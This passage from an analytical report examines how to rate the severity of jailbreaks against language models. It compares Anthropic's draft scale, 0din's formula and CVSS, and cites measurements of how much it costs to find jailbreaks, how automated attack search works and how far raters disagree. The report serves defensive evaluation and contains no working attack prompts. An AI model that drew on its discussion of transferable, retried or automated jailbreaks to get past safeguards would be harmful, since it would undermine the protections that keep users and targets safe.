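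### Whether other developers' models count

Some techniques work on many models. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Jailbreaks can also work on models from different developers. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes some that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on frontier systems.

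Anthropic's breadth axis doesn't count how many vendors or models a technique affects. 0din's formula gives up to 2.5 points out of 10 for the number of vendors and up to 1.5 for the number of models, compared with up to 3 for flexibility across subjects. A technique that works on many companies' models but only one subject could therefore outscore one that works on every subject but only one company's model, if their outputs were equally dangerous.

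That seems backwards for measuring harm, at least in the short term. An attacker who can get a complete attack out of one model gains little from getting the same attack out of nine others. The number of models matters more for how developers respond. If a technique works on only one model, that model's developer can fix the problem alone, but if it works on ten, an attacker can switch to another model after the first fix.

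Still, adding the number of models to scope would mix two quantities in one score. It would also be hard to reconcile with a strict capability baseline, which lowers a jailbreak's score when rival models are just as vulnerable. A simple solution would be to score scope by number of tasks and list the affected models beside the score.

### Techniques that work everywhere but rarely

A technique that succeeds on 2% of attempts in every category could be read as having very wide scope, because it sometimes works in all of them, or hardly any, because it nearly always fails.

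Whether a technique with a 2% success rate is broad or narrow depends on whether retrying helps. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance, an attacker who tries the same task 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts at each of five steps, the attacker would complete all five about 49% of the time. The technique is then broad but slow, and its many failed attempts give monitoring a good chance to catch it. The 2% could also mean that the technique always works on one request in 50 and never works on the others, in which case retrying doesn't help and the technique is narrow.

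A tester can distinguish the two cases by repeating each request. Franco's results suggest that the pattern is closer to the second, at least for one type of attack, which had up to three rounds to succeed on each request. Of the 477 initial successes against Fable 5, 247 came in the first round. If every round had had the same small, independent chance of success, each would have produced about 160. The attack apparently succeeded quickly on some requests and failed repeatedly on others.

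Raters could handle this by agreeing on a limit, such as 20 attempts per request, and counting a task as covered if the technique usually succeeds within that limit. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but two companies that used the same one could compare their scores. Raters would also need to avoid lowering the score twice for the same weakness, because a technique that takes hundreds of attempts is both harder to use and less reliable.

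## Ease of deployment: effort, skill and access to the technique

Ease of deployment is how little effort and skill it takes to put a jailbreak to harmful use. Ferreira lists it as a single factor, though the Forum may still divide it when raters assign a score. The Anthropic draft divides it into two axes. Ease of weaponization is the effort needed to go from knowing the technique to having a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. The definitions and scoring steps below come from that draft.

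Anthropic groups these two axes because both affect how quickly a jailbreak can become a real-world problem, whereas capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets. A jailbreak that could help someone shut down a hospital does no harm until an attacker obtains it and gets it to work, which gives the developer time to fix it.

One practical reason to score effort and access separately is that a rater can measure effort by testing the technique, but has to find out who knows about it to judge access. Access can also change faster than effort. People may take weeks to simplify a difficult technique, but a single post can make it available to everyone within hours. If the Forum uses one score for both, its raters will need a rule for how much a leak should raise that score.

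### Skill in hacking and skill in prompting

An attacker may need expertise in computer security, in prompting language models, or in both. Anthropic counts security expertise under capability gain and prompting expertise under ease of weaponization. A rater therefore asks separately whether the output would speed up a security expert and whether someone with little experience of language models could get it.

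A jailbreak's output scores higher if it helps security experts than if it helps only beginners, while its ease of deployment scores higher if anybody can use the technique than if only expert prompters can. The worst jailbreak therefore gives expert-level hacking help to someone who has little skill with chatbots.

A jailbreak can score high on capability gain but low on ease of weaponization. In one hypothetical case, a jailbroken model writes a working exploit for a fully updated web browser, which very few specialists could do, but getting it to do so takes someone with years of practice two days of careful prompting.

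A jailbreak might be a fixed paragraph that anyone can paste in to make the model write a script that collects the saved passwords from a stolen laptop. Free tools do nearly the same job, so the script saves a beginner only an hour or so. This jailbreak would score high for ease of weaponization and low for capability gain.

The division is less clear when the attacker has to finish the model's work. A jailbroken model might write an exploit that crashes a program but doesn't take control of it, leaving a security expert with another day's work. That work is part of the effort between knowing the technique and having a working attack, so it should lower the ease of weaponization. But it also requires security expertise that the model didn't supply, which lowers the capability gain. A rater who follows both definitions literally will penalise the jailbreak twice for one shortcoming. It would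 be better to count missing security expertise only under capability gain, and to count prompting and routine labour, such as renting servers, under ease of weaponization.

Anthropic's wording is also unclear about the difference between its two ease axes, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Its summary of ease of weaponization covers whether "reproducing or finding" the technique takes advanced skill with language models, but its full definition applies to an attacker who already has the recipe. Under the full definition, the difficulty of finding a technique counts only towards discoverability. This reading is more useful because a technique can be very hard to invent but very easy to copy.

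### Scoring ease of weaponization

Anthropic gives a jailbreak a higher score for ease of weaponization when it leaves less of the work to the user and requires less expertise with language models.

The person who found the jailbreak is a poor judge of how easy it is to use. After weeks of practice, they may correct small problems without noticing and call the technique simple when a newcomer would fail at it. A fairer test is to give written instructions to several people who have never used the jailbreak, then record how many succeed and how long they take. Volunteers could do this on harmless tasks that the safeguards also block, so that nobody has to produce a real weapon.

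*Security Stress Test* evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with very weak safeguards, in May 2026. It reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone with access to the model's API, the connection through which other software sends it requests, could use the old public jailbreak that still worked on the model.

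Those percentages measure success in getting past the safeguards, while Anthropic's axis also covers the work needed to go from there to a running attack. Cybersecurity usually requires less of that work than biology, where the attacker still has to do laboratory work, so the same technique could deserve a high score for cyber attacks and a low one for biological weapons. If the November framework extends to biology, its raters would probably have to score each domain separately.

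The model's strength also matters. A model that can run an exploit, detect that it failed and try again leaves the attacker with little to do. If the same jailbreak wording works on a company's next, more capable model, the jailbreak may score higher on both capability gain and ease of weaponization, even though the technique is no simpler. The two axes will therefore often rise together, though this isn't necessarily double counting, since the attacker gets better output and also does less work.

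### Discoverability, from public to secret

A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. Anthropic gives a zero if the technique requires months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

These descriptions overlap. If a researcher finds a jailbreak in ten minutes and tells only the developer, the jailbreak is both easy to find, which earns the full score, and confidential, which earns a zero. A technique that a team spent six months developing and then published also fits both ends of the scale.

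A rater can resolve both cases by scoring whichever is easier for an attacker, learning the technique from someone else or finding it independently. Publication makes the six-month technique easy to learn, so it should get the full score. The ten-minute technique should also score at or near the top, because the next curious user may soon find it even if it is kept secret. Under this rule, a technique scores zero only if it is both hard to find and kept secret, which is stricter than Anthropic's "and/or".

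The table applies the rule to some invented cases. Anthropic's descriptions settle the top and bottom rows, and the scores between them are estimates.

| Who knows the technique | How hard it is to find independently | Reasonable score |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who reads a public forum | Makes no difference | Full |
| One trusted reporter | A casual user could stumble on it | Full or nearly full |
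| Several hundred members of a private chat group | A skilled tester needs a week | High |
| A criminal who sells it to a few buyers | A skilled tester needs a month | Middle |
| One trusted reporter | A skilled tester needs a week | Middle or low |
| One trusted reporter and the developer | Specialists need months | Zero |

Whether the finder of a jailbreak can be "trusted" to keep it confidential is a judgement that depends partly on whether they have somewhere to report it. Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Someone who finds a jailbreak in another company's model may have to send it to a general address and hope for a reply, or may lose patience and publish it. A rater who assumes confidentiality should therefore check whether the finder has agreed to it, and until when.

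### Rescoring after a leak

Discoverability can go from zero to the full score in a day. On Monday, a technique may be known only to the team that spent four months creating it and to the model developer's staff. If someone posts it on a forum on Tuesday, anyone can copy it, even though neither the model nor the technique has changed.

Other scores may also rise, but more slowly. People who see the post will probably simplify the technique and package it as a ready-made tool, which raises the ease of weaponization. They will also try it on requests that the original team never tested. If any of these work, the original breadth score was too low.

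When raters score capability gain after a jailbreak has leaked, they have to leave that jailbreak out of the baseline, along with anything attackers can do only because of it. Raters measure the gain against what attackers already have, which after a leak includes the jailbreak itself, so a literal comparison would reduce the gain to zero just when the technique became most dangerous.

The Anthropic draft has no rule for when to rescore a jailbreak after a leak. A regular review would suit capability gain, which tends to fall gradually as public tools improve, but a quarterly review could catch a leak almost three months late. Discoverability should be rescored as soon as someone learns that the technique has spread. That score should almost never come back down, because copies remain after a forum post is deleted, and the technique stays available to attackers until the developer blocks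 it.

CVSS handles a similar problem by separating the properties of a software flaw that stay the same from those that change. Its base score covers the stable properties, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network. In the current version, a separate metric called exploit maturity covers whether attack code is public and whether attackers have already used the flaw. Analysts can update this metric without reassessing the rest.

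Raters could do much the same for jailbreaks by recording both the current score and the score if the technique became public. The second score would take almost no extra work, since only discoverability has to change. Comparing the two would let a developer see in advance how much its assessment depends on other people not disclosing the technique.

To notice a leak, a developer can watch public forums and search its own traffic for the technique. It may also hear from competitors. The Frontier Model Forum gives attack vectors and potential threat actors as examples of what its members may share. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet monthly with model providers to monitor the balance between attack and defence. These meetings would be too infrequent to catch a leak quickly, but they could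 help developers see whether jailbreaks in general are becoming easier to find, which should affect the scores of techniques that are still secret.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The part of discoverability that depends on difficulty can be measured, at least roughly, by how much money a jailbreak takes to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

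The cost per universal jailbreak was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference probably matters little to a criminal who hopes to extort thousands of dollars from a company. At either price, a jailbreak is much closer to "might as well be public" than to requiring months of specialist work. The more important difference is between those two models and the two for which the testers found no universal jailbreak.

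That result shows only that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost more than the testers spent, or that their methods were unsuited to finding one. It doesn't establish how much one would cost, and an attacker with more money or a different idea might still succeed.

The prices also cover only the search for a technique. Once someone has paid $278 to find one and posted it, others can get it for free. Safeguards that are expensive to break therefore delay the first attacker much more than they delay people who use the technique after it leaks.

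The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured difficulty in expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. The institute's testers took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly a fortyfold increase. Davies, whose team looks for such attacks, describes working with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers, and helping both companies fix attacks. Repeated testing and repair may explain some of the increase in difficulty.

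If an expert costs $100 an hour, ten minutes of work costs about $17 and seven hours about $700. The institute's figures are therefore in the same general range as FAR.AI's, but the tests covered different models and harms, so the figures are not a sound basis for ranking the models. The bottom of Anthropic's scale is three months of full-time specialist work, or around 500 hours, which is about 70 times as long as seven hours. The institute's figures are a year old, however, and the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the best safeguards have improved since.

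Discoverability is a property of one technique, but both sets of measurements describe a whole model. FAR.AI's $278 is the cost of finding some universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a particular reported jailbreak could cost far more, because a new search may well find a different one.

### When software does the searching

Both of Anthropic's ease axes depend partly on human skill, and automated search reduces the need for it. A program can send a prompt, read the refusal, rewrite the prompt and try again thousands of times. The attacker then has to pay for the program and know how to run it, but doesn't need to know how to write a good jailbreak.

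This makes "months of specialist work" an unreliable measure of effort. A search that takes a person 500 hours would take 50 AI agents ten hours if they divided it evenly and worked at human speed. A technique that deserved a zero when only people could look for it might deserve a middling score once a suitable search tool is available. The same applies to ease of weaponization, because software can also adapt a known recipe to each new request. Raters could account for this by estimating the money and time an attacker would need with the best tools available, and recording the date of the estimate.

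Some models are still hard to break with automated attacks. Franco's, for example, almost never succeeded against Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests. Monitoring may also detect the many failed attempts, and the developer can then close the accounts responsible. Skill probably matters least against weak safeguards, where a short automated search is enough, and still matters against the strongest ones, where a person may have to devise an attack that the software would not generate.

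Developers can use the same tools to test a discoverability score. A rater could start an automated search from scratch 20 times, with a fixed budget for each run, and count how many runs find the reported technique. If none do, the chance of finding it in any one run could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That chance is too high to justify a score of zero if hundreds of attackers are searching, but the test is better evidence than the finder's recollection of how hard the work was.

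### Whether anyone else has found it

A score of zero for a confidential technique assumes that nobody else has found it. The reporter can promise to keep the technique secret but can't know whether anyone else has discovered it, and an attacker with a valuable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret too.

Even small chances of rediscovery add up. If 50 other people or groups are looking for the technique, and each has an independent 1% chance per month of finding it, there is about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them has found it after one month, and about a 22% chance after three. A score of zero that was right when the report arrived would therefore probably be wrong three months later, even if nobody leaked the technique.

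Fifty is an invented number, but many people do search for jailbreaks. Gray Swan gets the attacks for its tests from public competitions. It lists 19 competitions and counts 8.5 million conversations in which people tried to make models misbehave. Searchers also read the same research and start from the same old jailbreaks, which makes them more likely to find the same technique than if each had started from nothing.

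Reports to developers provide some evidence of how often different people find the same jailbreak. If two teams working separately each find 20 jailbreaks in a model and five are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 20 ÷ 5, or 80. A third team that finds 20 would then have about a one-in-four chance of finding any particular one. The estimate assumes that all the jailbreaks are equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher than 80. The chance of rediscovery is also above one in four for an easy technique and below it for a hard one.

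At present, two researchers could report the same technique to two companies, and each company could score it as if only one trusted person knew it. CNAS's proposal to collect new jailbreak reports in one place would make such overlaps easier to see. A second independent report should raise the discoverability score even if both reporters are trustworthy, because it shows that at least two people found the technique.

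If the teams' findings hardly overlap, each reported technique is more likely to be secret, but the model probably has many more jailbreaks that nobody has reported. If a model has 1,000 equally findable jailbreaks, an attacker who finds one has a 0.1% chance of finding the one in the report. Every report could therefore correctly receive a low discoverability score even though an attacker could find a different jailbreak in an afternoon.

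## How the factor scores become one rating

Ferreira describes the November framework as a CVSS-style rating system with three factors. This description doesn't specify how the Forum combines the factors, how many severity levels there are or where the cut-offs lie. "CVSS-style" could refer to two different methods, because CVSS version 3.1 calculates its score with a formula, while version 4.0 takes it from a ranking made by experts. The Anthropic draft uses a simpler method than either, since raters add up the scores.

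### The rule in the Anthropic draft

A rater scores capability gain first. If the score is 0, the rater stops and the finding is CJS-0, which Anthropic labels "None" or "Informational". Otherwise, the rater also scores breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, adds the four numbers and reads the level from a table. The levels above CJS-0 are Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) and Critical (CJS-4).

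The table gives a provisional level. Raters may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

The table below gives the two ends of each axis. It draws on Anthropic's draft and on Resilient Cyber, which reproduces the criteria from the June outline.

| Axis | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
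| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes a lot of skilled prompting and many retries | Works on a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Mitchell reports two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

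The SQL injection example would score high on some of the other axes, since anyone can find a tutorial and follow it. Capability gain runs from 0 to 4. If the other axes have the same range, then without the stopping rule, full marks for ease of weaponization and discoverability would give the example 8 points out of 16.

The calculations below also assume that every axis runs from 0 to 4. They compare totals and do not assign Anthropic's levels, because those depend on its cut-offs.

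### Why adding the scores can make sense

Adding may seem the wrong operation, because the things that make a jailbreak dangerous multiply one another. A rough estimate of the harm would be:

expected harm = attackers who obtain the technique × share who get it to work × targets per attacker × extra damage per target

Suppose 1,000 attackers obtain a jailbreak, 10% of them get it to work, each successful attacker hits five targets, and the jailbreak adds $10,000 of damage per target. The expected harm is $5 million. If only 100 attackers obtain it, the expected harm falls to $500,000.

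Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that gives that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. For any positive numbers:

log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d

The logarithms of the four numbers in the example are 3, −1, 0.7 and 4. They add up to 6.7, and 10 to the power of 6.7 is about 5 million, the same answer as before.

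If each axis score is roughly the logarithm of a risk factor, adding the scores amounts to multiplying the factors. For example, if each point triples the risk, a jailbreak with a total of 10 is nine times as dangerous as one with a total of 8.

This fits Anthropic's intention that each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", referring to the levels rather than the axis scores. Treating the axis scores as logarithms too is an interpretation, but without a similar assumption there is little reason to expect adding them to produce exponential levels.

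The size of a point is hard to reconcile with the size of a level, however. With 16 points and four levels above zero, each level covers about four points on average. If every point triples the risk, four points multiply it by 81, which is much more than "several times". If each level is five times as serious as the last, a point multiplies the risk by only about 1.5. A capability gain of 4 would then be only about 3.3 times as risky as a gain of 1, which seems far too small a gap between a tool that does an expert's work and a slightly better scanner.

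### What a zero means

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so on this interpretation a score of zero multiplies the risk by one, leaving it unchanged. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability gets no points for breadth, but it can still do as much harm as that vulnerability allows. A zero for discoverability also leaves some risk, which is reasonable because others may find a secret technique independently.

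Capability gain has to work differently from the other three axes. If a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, it causes no extra damage per target, so the whole product is zero however many people have the technique. But as a factor approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no finite score could cancel the points from the other axes. Anthropic therefore needs a separate stopping rule for this case.

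The drawback is a very large jump in the rating between a gain of 0 and a gain of 1. A public, universal and effortless jailbreak with a gain of 1 has a total of 13 out of 16. If the rater decides that its small advantage over free tools is negligible, the gain becomes 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. A one-point change on any other axis moves the total by only one.

The Fable 5 finding of June 2026 is close to this boundary. Anthropic's tests on other models suggest a gain of zero, which would determine the rating by itself. A rater who thought Fable 5 was slightly faster or more reliable than those models might have scored the gain as 1, and the other three axes would then have counted in full.

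When capability gain is above zero, it affects the total less than any other axis. Its score then ranges from 1 to 4, so it can change the total by only three points, while each of the other axes can change it by four. This is odd in a scale whose main purpose is to measure the capabilities that a jailbreak gives to attackers. Anthropic could correct this by, for example, counting capability gain twice.

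### Three jailbreaks worked through

The three jailbreaks in the table are invented.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit method | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Password prompt | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Flaw finder | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The exploit method gets the model to write expert-level attack code for many kinds of software. A fairly skilled prompter needs several tries to make it work. Only a trusted researcher and the developer know the method, and a specialist team would probably need some weeks to find it independently.

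The password prompt from the earlier example is a pasted paragraph that produces a password-collecting script. In this case, the prompt is on a public forum and also produces one or two similar scripts. All of these scripts are only slightly better than those available for free.

Both jailbreaks total 10, so they get the same provisional level wherever the cut-offs lie. The exploit method scores three points higher on capability gain and two higher on breadth, but the password prompt offsets this by scoring five points higher on the two ease axes combined.

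If each point triples the risk, the exploit method gives an attacker 243 times as much help, and the password prompt is 243 times as easy to get and use. The tie is fair only if those ratios are about right. They may not be, because publication can increase the number of people who know a technique from five to 50,000, a factor of 10,000, and discoverability has only four points to cover that increase. But most forum readers will never attack anyone, so the risk may grow less than the readership.

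The exploit method might have led to severe attacks that nobody could otherwise have carried out, whereas the password prompt mostly saves petty criminals some time. A developer would want to know which of the two it had, but can't tell from the total. On this 16-point scale, 62 combinations of scores add up to 10. Raters should therefore publish the four scores alongside the level, much as CVSS analysts publish a string of abbreviations that records each grade behind a score.

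The flaw finder is a narrow, unreliable technique that rarely produces anything useful. If one of its outputs is a previously unknown critical flaw in software that runs on millions of servers, the total stays at 3, but raters may raise the level as far as they think the flaw deserves. Such a severe output is one of Anthropic's reasons for an upward adjustment.

Raters can't set a level below the one in the table, even if they agree that the password prompt is a nuisance and that 10 points overstate the danger. Their only option is to rescore an axis if the facts support it. For example, if a free tool that does everything the scripts do appears the following week, the capability gain falls to zero and the password prompt becomes CJS-0. This is consistent with the table's floor because the floor applies to one assessment, and the new baseline calls for another, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell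 example.

The November framework might separate the two jailbreaks that tie in the Anthropic draft, where half of the points come from the two ease axes. If the Forum scored ease of deployment once, from 0 to 4, and added its three factors, the password prompt would get 1 + 1 + 4, or 6 out of 12. The exploit method would get 4 + 3 plus 1 or 2 for ease, or 8 to 9, and would rank higher. The Forum could avoid this shift by giving ease of deployment double weight. A CJS total and a Forum rating should not be treated as interchangeable unless the Forum's weights turn out to match.

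### Raising the level by judgement

Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising a level and allows others. The first is an output so severe that it alone warrants a response, as with the flaw finder.

The second is that the developer has no near-term mitigation, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model that will take a long time to patch. None of the four axes measures how long the danger lasts. If attackers use a technique at a steady rate, a fix that takes 100 days allows 20 times as many attacks as one that takes five. If each point represents a tripling of risk, that would be worth between two and three extra points.

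Version 3.1 of CVSS had an optional metric that lowered the score once an official fix existed, but version 4.0 dropped it. One reason to leave out such metrics is that they mix how bad a problem is with how hard it is to solve, and a developer may want to see the two separately.

The third reason is that a jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially worse risk. One technique might get the model to find unknown flaws, though it still refuses to exploit them, while a second gets it to write exploits, but only for flaws the attacker can already describe. Each covers only part of an attack when scored alone, but together they may take an attacker from a piece of software to a working break-in.

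Raters then have to decide whether to raise one finding or both. Raising both seems right while both are open, but once the developer fixes one, the other should return to its calculated level. The floor allows this because the rating would not drop below the calculated level. A jailbreak with no capability gain should rarely need raising for being part of a chain, because an attacker can do that part with existing tools.

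Anthropic does not limit how far raters may raise a level or say who should approve the change. Two companies could therefore agree on all four scores but publish different levels. If they record the calculated level and the reason for any increase, an outsider can at least see where their ratings diverged.

The ban on lowering a calculated level makes sense given the disputes over severity that Gleave describes. Without it, a company could lower any rating it found embarrassing. A company that wants a low rating can still argue for lower axis scores, most effectively by claiming that the capability gain is zero.

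The floor also tends to push ratings upwards over time. Raters can use their judgement to raise a level that is too low, but they can lower one that is too high only by revisiting their score on one of the axes. Erring upwards is probably better for a safety scale, although too many high ratings would make the top levels less informative.

### How CVSS 3.1 calculates a score

In version 3.1, an analyst grades a software flaw on eight base metrics. Three cover damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), which roughly means secrets leaking, data changing and systems going down. Four cover how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be (attack vector, AV), how complex the attack is (attack complexity, AC), what privileges it requires (privileges required, PR) and whether a user has to do something first (user interaction, UI). The eighth, scope, covers whether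 the damage spreads beyond the component with the flaw, and is unrelated to the scope of a jailbreak.

Each grade stands for a number. For example, a flaw that attackers can reach over the internet gets 0.85 for attack vector, and one that requires physical contact with the device gets 0.2. When the damage doesn't spread, the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

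Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, the base score is zero however easy the flaw is to exploit, which is the same kind of stopping rule as Anthropic's. 0din's jailbreak score is a weighted sum without this rule, so a harmless technique could in principle earn up to 7 of the 10 points. But 0din's bounty programme accepts a jailbreak only if the output reaches 70% on a test of harmful content, so harmless techniques should mostly be excluded before anyone scores them.

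In CVSS 3.1, easy access can also offset limited damage. For example, a flaw might leak a little confidential information to anyone on the internet, without requiring a login, special conditions or any action by a user. Its impact score of 1.4 and exploitability score of 3.9 add up to a base score of 5.3.

A second flaw gives complete control of a device, but only to someone who has physical access and high privileges, attacks under difficult conditions and gets a user to help. Its impact score is 5.9 and its exploitability score is 0.1, for a base score of 6.0. Both flaws rate as Medium (4.0 to 6.9), even though the second does much more damage. A flaw as easy to exploit as the first and as damaging as the second would score 9.8, which is Critical.

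Anthropic's five levels have the same names as those in CVSS: None, Low, Medium, High and Critical. This makes the scale familiar to security teams but could also mislead them. CVSS divides a 10-point range into levels without defining each as several times as serious as the one below it, so a High jailbreak and a High software flaw may not be equally urgent.

### Arithmetic on ranked categories

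In 2018, Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute criticised the CVSS formula in *Towards Improving CVSS*, partly because it does arithmetic on ranked categories. The grades put flaws in order, but they don't measure the distance between one grade and the next. In the formula, a flaw that requires low privileges gets 0.62 and one that requires high privileges gets 0.27, so the first counts as about 2.3 times as exploitable, although the labels "low" and "high" would fit a ratio of 1.5 or 10 equally well.

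The finishing order of a race has the same limitation. If one runner comes first and third in two races and another comes second in both, each runner's places add up to four. Their total times could still differ by minutes, because places don't show how far apart the runners finished.

The objection applies fully to Anthropic's sum. The scores from 0 to 4 rank jailbreaks on each axis, but a gain of 4 need not be as far above 3 as 3 is above 2. If the designers had numbered the five grades of capability gain 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 to reflect how much worse expert-level output is, the grades would be in the same order, but the exploit method's total would rise from 10 to 14 (8 + 3 + 2 + 1) while the password prompt's stayed at 10.

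They could instead have used those numbers for discoverability, because publication gives a technique to many more people. The exploit method would then stay at 10 and the password prompt would rise to 14. Both choices preserve the ranking on every axis but put the two jailbreaks in opposite orders.

The logarithm argument could justify adding the scores, but only if a point means about the same multiple of risk on every axis, which somebody would have to check against evidence. For discoverability, a developer could estimate how many attackers have techniques that score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and see whether the numbers grow by a constant factor. Capability gain would be harder to check, because few confirmed attacks can be traced to one jailbreak. Until someone checks, a sum is a reasonable way to sort jailbreaks roughly, but a difference of one or two points means little.

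### What CVSS 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 replaced the formula with a ranking. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of grades into 270 groups of roughly similar severity. Experts compared representative flaws from the groups, and the designers used the comparisons to order the groups from least to most severe. Experts also decided where in that order each severity level should begin. The designers then assigned numbers from 0 to 10, with small adjustments for differences inside a group.

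The sorting into groups uses logical conditions. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* sets out the conditions for damage to systems other than the one with the flaw. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities. The damage is in the top group if it could affect human safety through a loss of integrity or availability. Otherwise, a high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability puts it in the middle group. Without a high loss, it is in the bottom group, however many lesser losses there are.

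The scores are still subjective, because the order depends on which experts took part and what they thought was serious. The final number also looks more precise than the comparisons behind it. But the experts judged whole flaws, which is closer to what they do in practice than choosing between 0.62 and 0.68 for one property.

The same method would be far easier for jailbreaks. If the November framework gave each of its three factors five grades from 0 to 4, and a zero for capability gain ended the scoring, only 100 combinations would be left to rank. A committee could assign each one a level in a day or two. It could decide, for example, that a jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 never rises above Medium, or that a gain of 4 is always at least High, which a plain sum can't guarantee. The committee would have to check that raising the grade on any factor never lowered the level.

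FIRST, which maintains CVSS, also sets a useful default for missing information in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* specification. Threat and environmental metrics, such as exploit maturity and the importance of the affected system, take their highest-severity values unless an analyst fills them in. An analyst who learns that no attack code exists can then lower the score.

A jailbreak rater who doesn't know whether a technique has spread could likewise start discoverability at its maximum score and lower it as evidence comes in. In Anthropic's adjustment, judgement can only raise the level, but the two are compatible because lowering an axis score on new evidence doesn't override the total. A hurried rater might leave every unknown at its maximum, though, which would make most new reports look critical.

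### How far raters disagree

A combined rating can be no more consistent than the scores that go into it. In a 2023 study, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they graded some metrics inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. When 59 of them assessed the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68% gave different severity ratings than before. Most participants knew about the problems with CVSS and still considered it useful.

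CVSS has detailed guidance, worked examples and many years of use behind it, so a new jailbreak scale will probably do no better at first. Raters would have fewer grades to get wrong, since the Anthropic draft has four axes and CVSS 3.1 has eight base metrics. But some of the jailbreak axes require harder judgements. To score capability gain, a rater has to estimate how much time a piece of code would save an expert, whereas a CVSS rater can often establish as a plain fact whether an attacker can reach a flaw over the internet.

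Small errors in the scores can add up to a large error in the total. Suppose the correct scores for a jailbreak are 2 on every axis, for a total of 8. A lenient rater who scores every axis one point too low gets 4, and a strict rater who scores every axis one point too high gets 12. With invented cut-offs that divide the 16 points evenly, totals of 1 to 4 are Low, 5 to 8 Medium, 9 to 12 High and 13 to 16 Critical. The lenient rater then calls the jailbreak Low and the strict one calls it High, when the correct level is Medium.

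Errors in individual scores will often partly cancel in the total. Suppose a rater gets each score right 60% of the time, is one point too high 20% of the time and is one point too low the other 20%, with independent errors. The table shows the effect on the total, ignoring scores at the top and bottom of an axis, where a rater can err in only one direction.

| Error in the total | Chance |
|---|---|
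| None | 31% |
| One point | 46% |
| Two points | 19% |
| Three or four points | 4% |

With the even bands, a rater like this would assign the wrong level about 24% of the time, averaged over positions within a band. The error rate is about 35% for a jailbreak next to a cut-off and 13% for one nearer the middle. Two such raters working separately would disagree on a jailbreak's level about 35% of the time.

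These figures leave out the stopping rule, which makes rating errors more serious for jailbreaks with a small capability gain. If the correct capability gain is 1, the same rater has a 20% chance of scoring it 0, and the jailbreak then drops to CJS-0 even if the other three scores are correct. That one-point error would move the password prompt from 10 points to "Informational". A second rater should check every zero for capability gain before the scoring stops.

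Using several raters would help reduce the remaining error. If three people score independently and average their totals, the typical error falls by about 40%. But averaging doesn't reduce errors they share. Three employees of the same developer may all be too lenient, or all be unaware of the same free tool, and their agreement would then be misleading.

No one appears to have published a comparable test of the Anthropic draft or the November framework. The nearest evidence is on a much simpler question, whether an answer is harmful. Franco's tests used five AI judges, and the success rate against Opus 4.8 was more than seven times as high when one judge's vote was enough as when all five had to agree. Judges who disagree that much on a yes-or-no question are unlikely to agree closely on four scores from 0 to 4, though human experts with a good rubric might do better.

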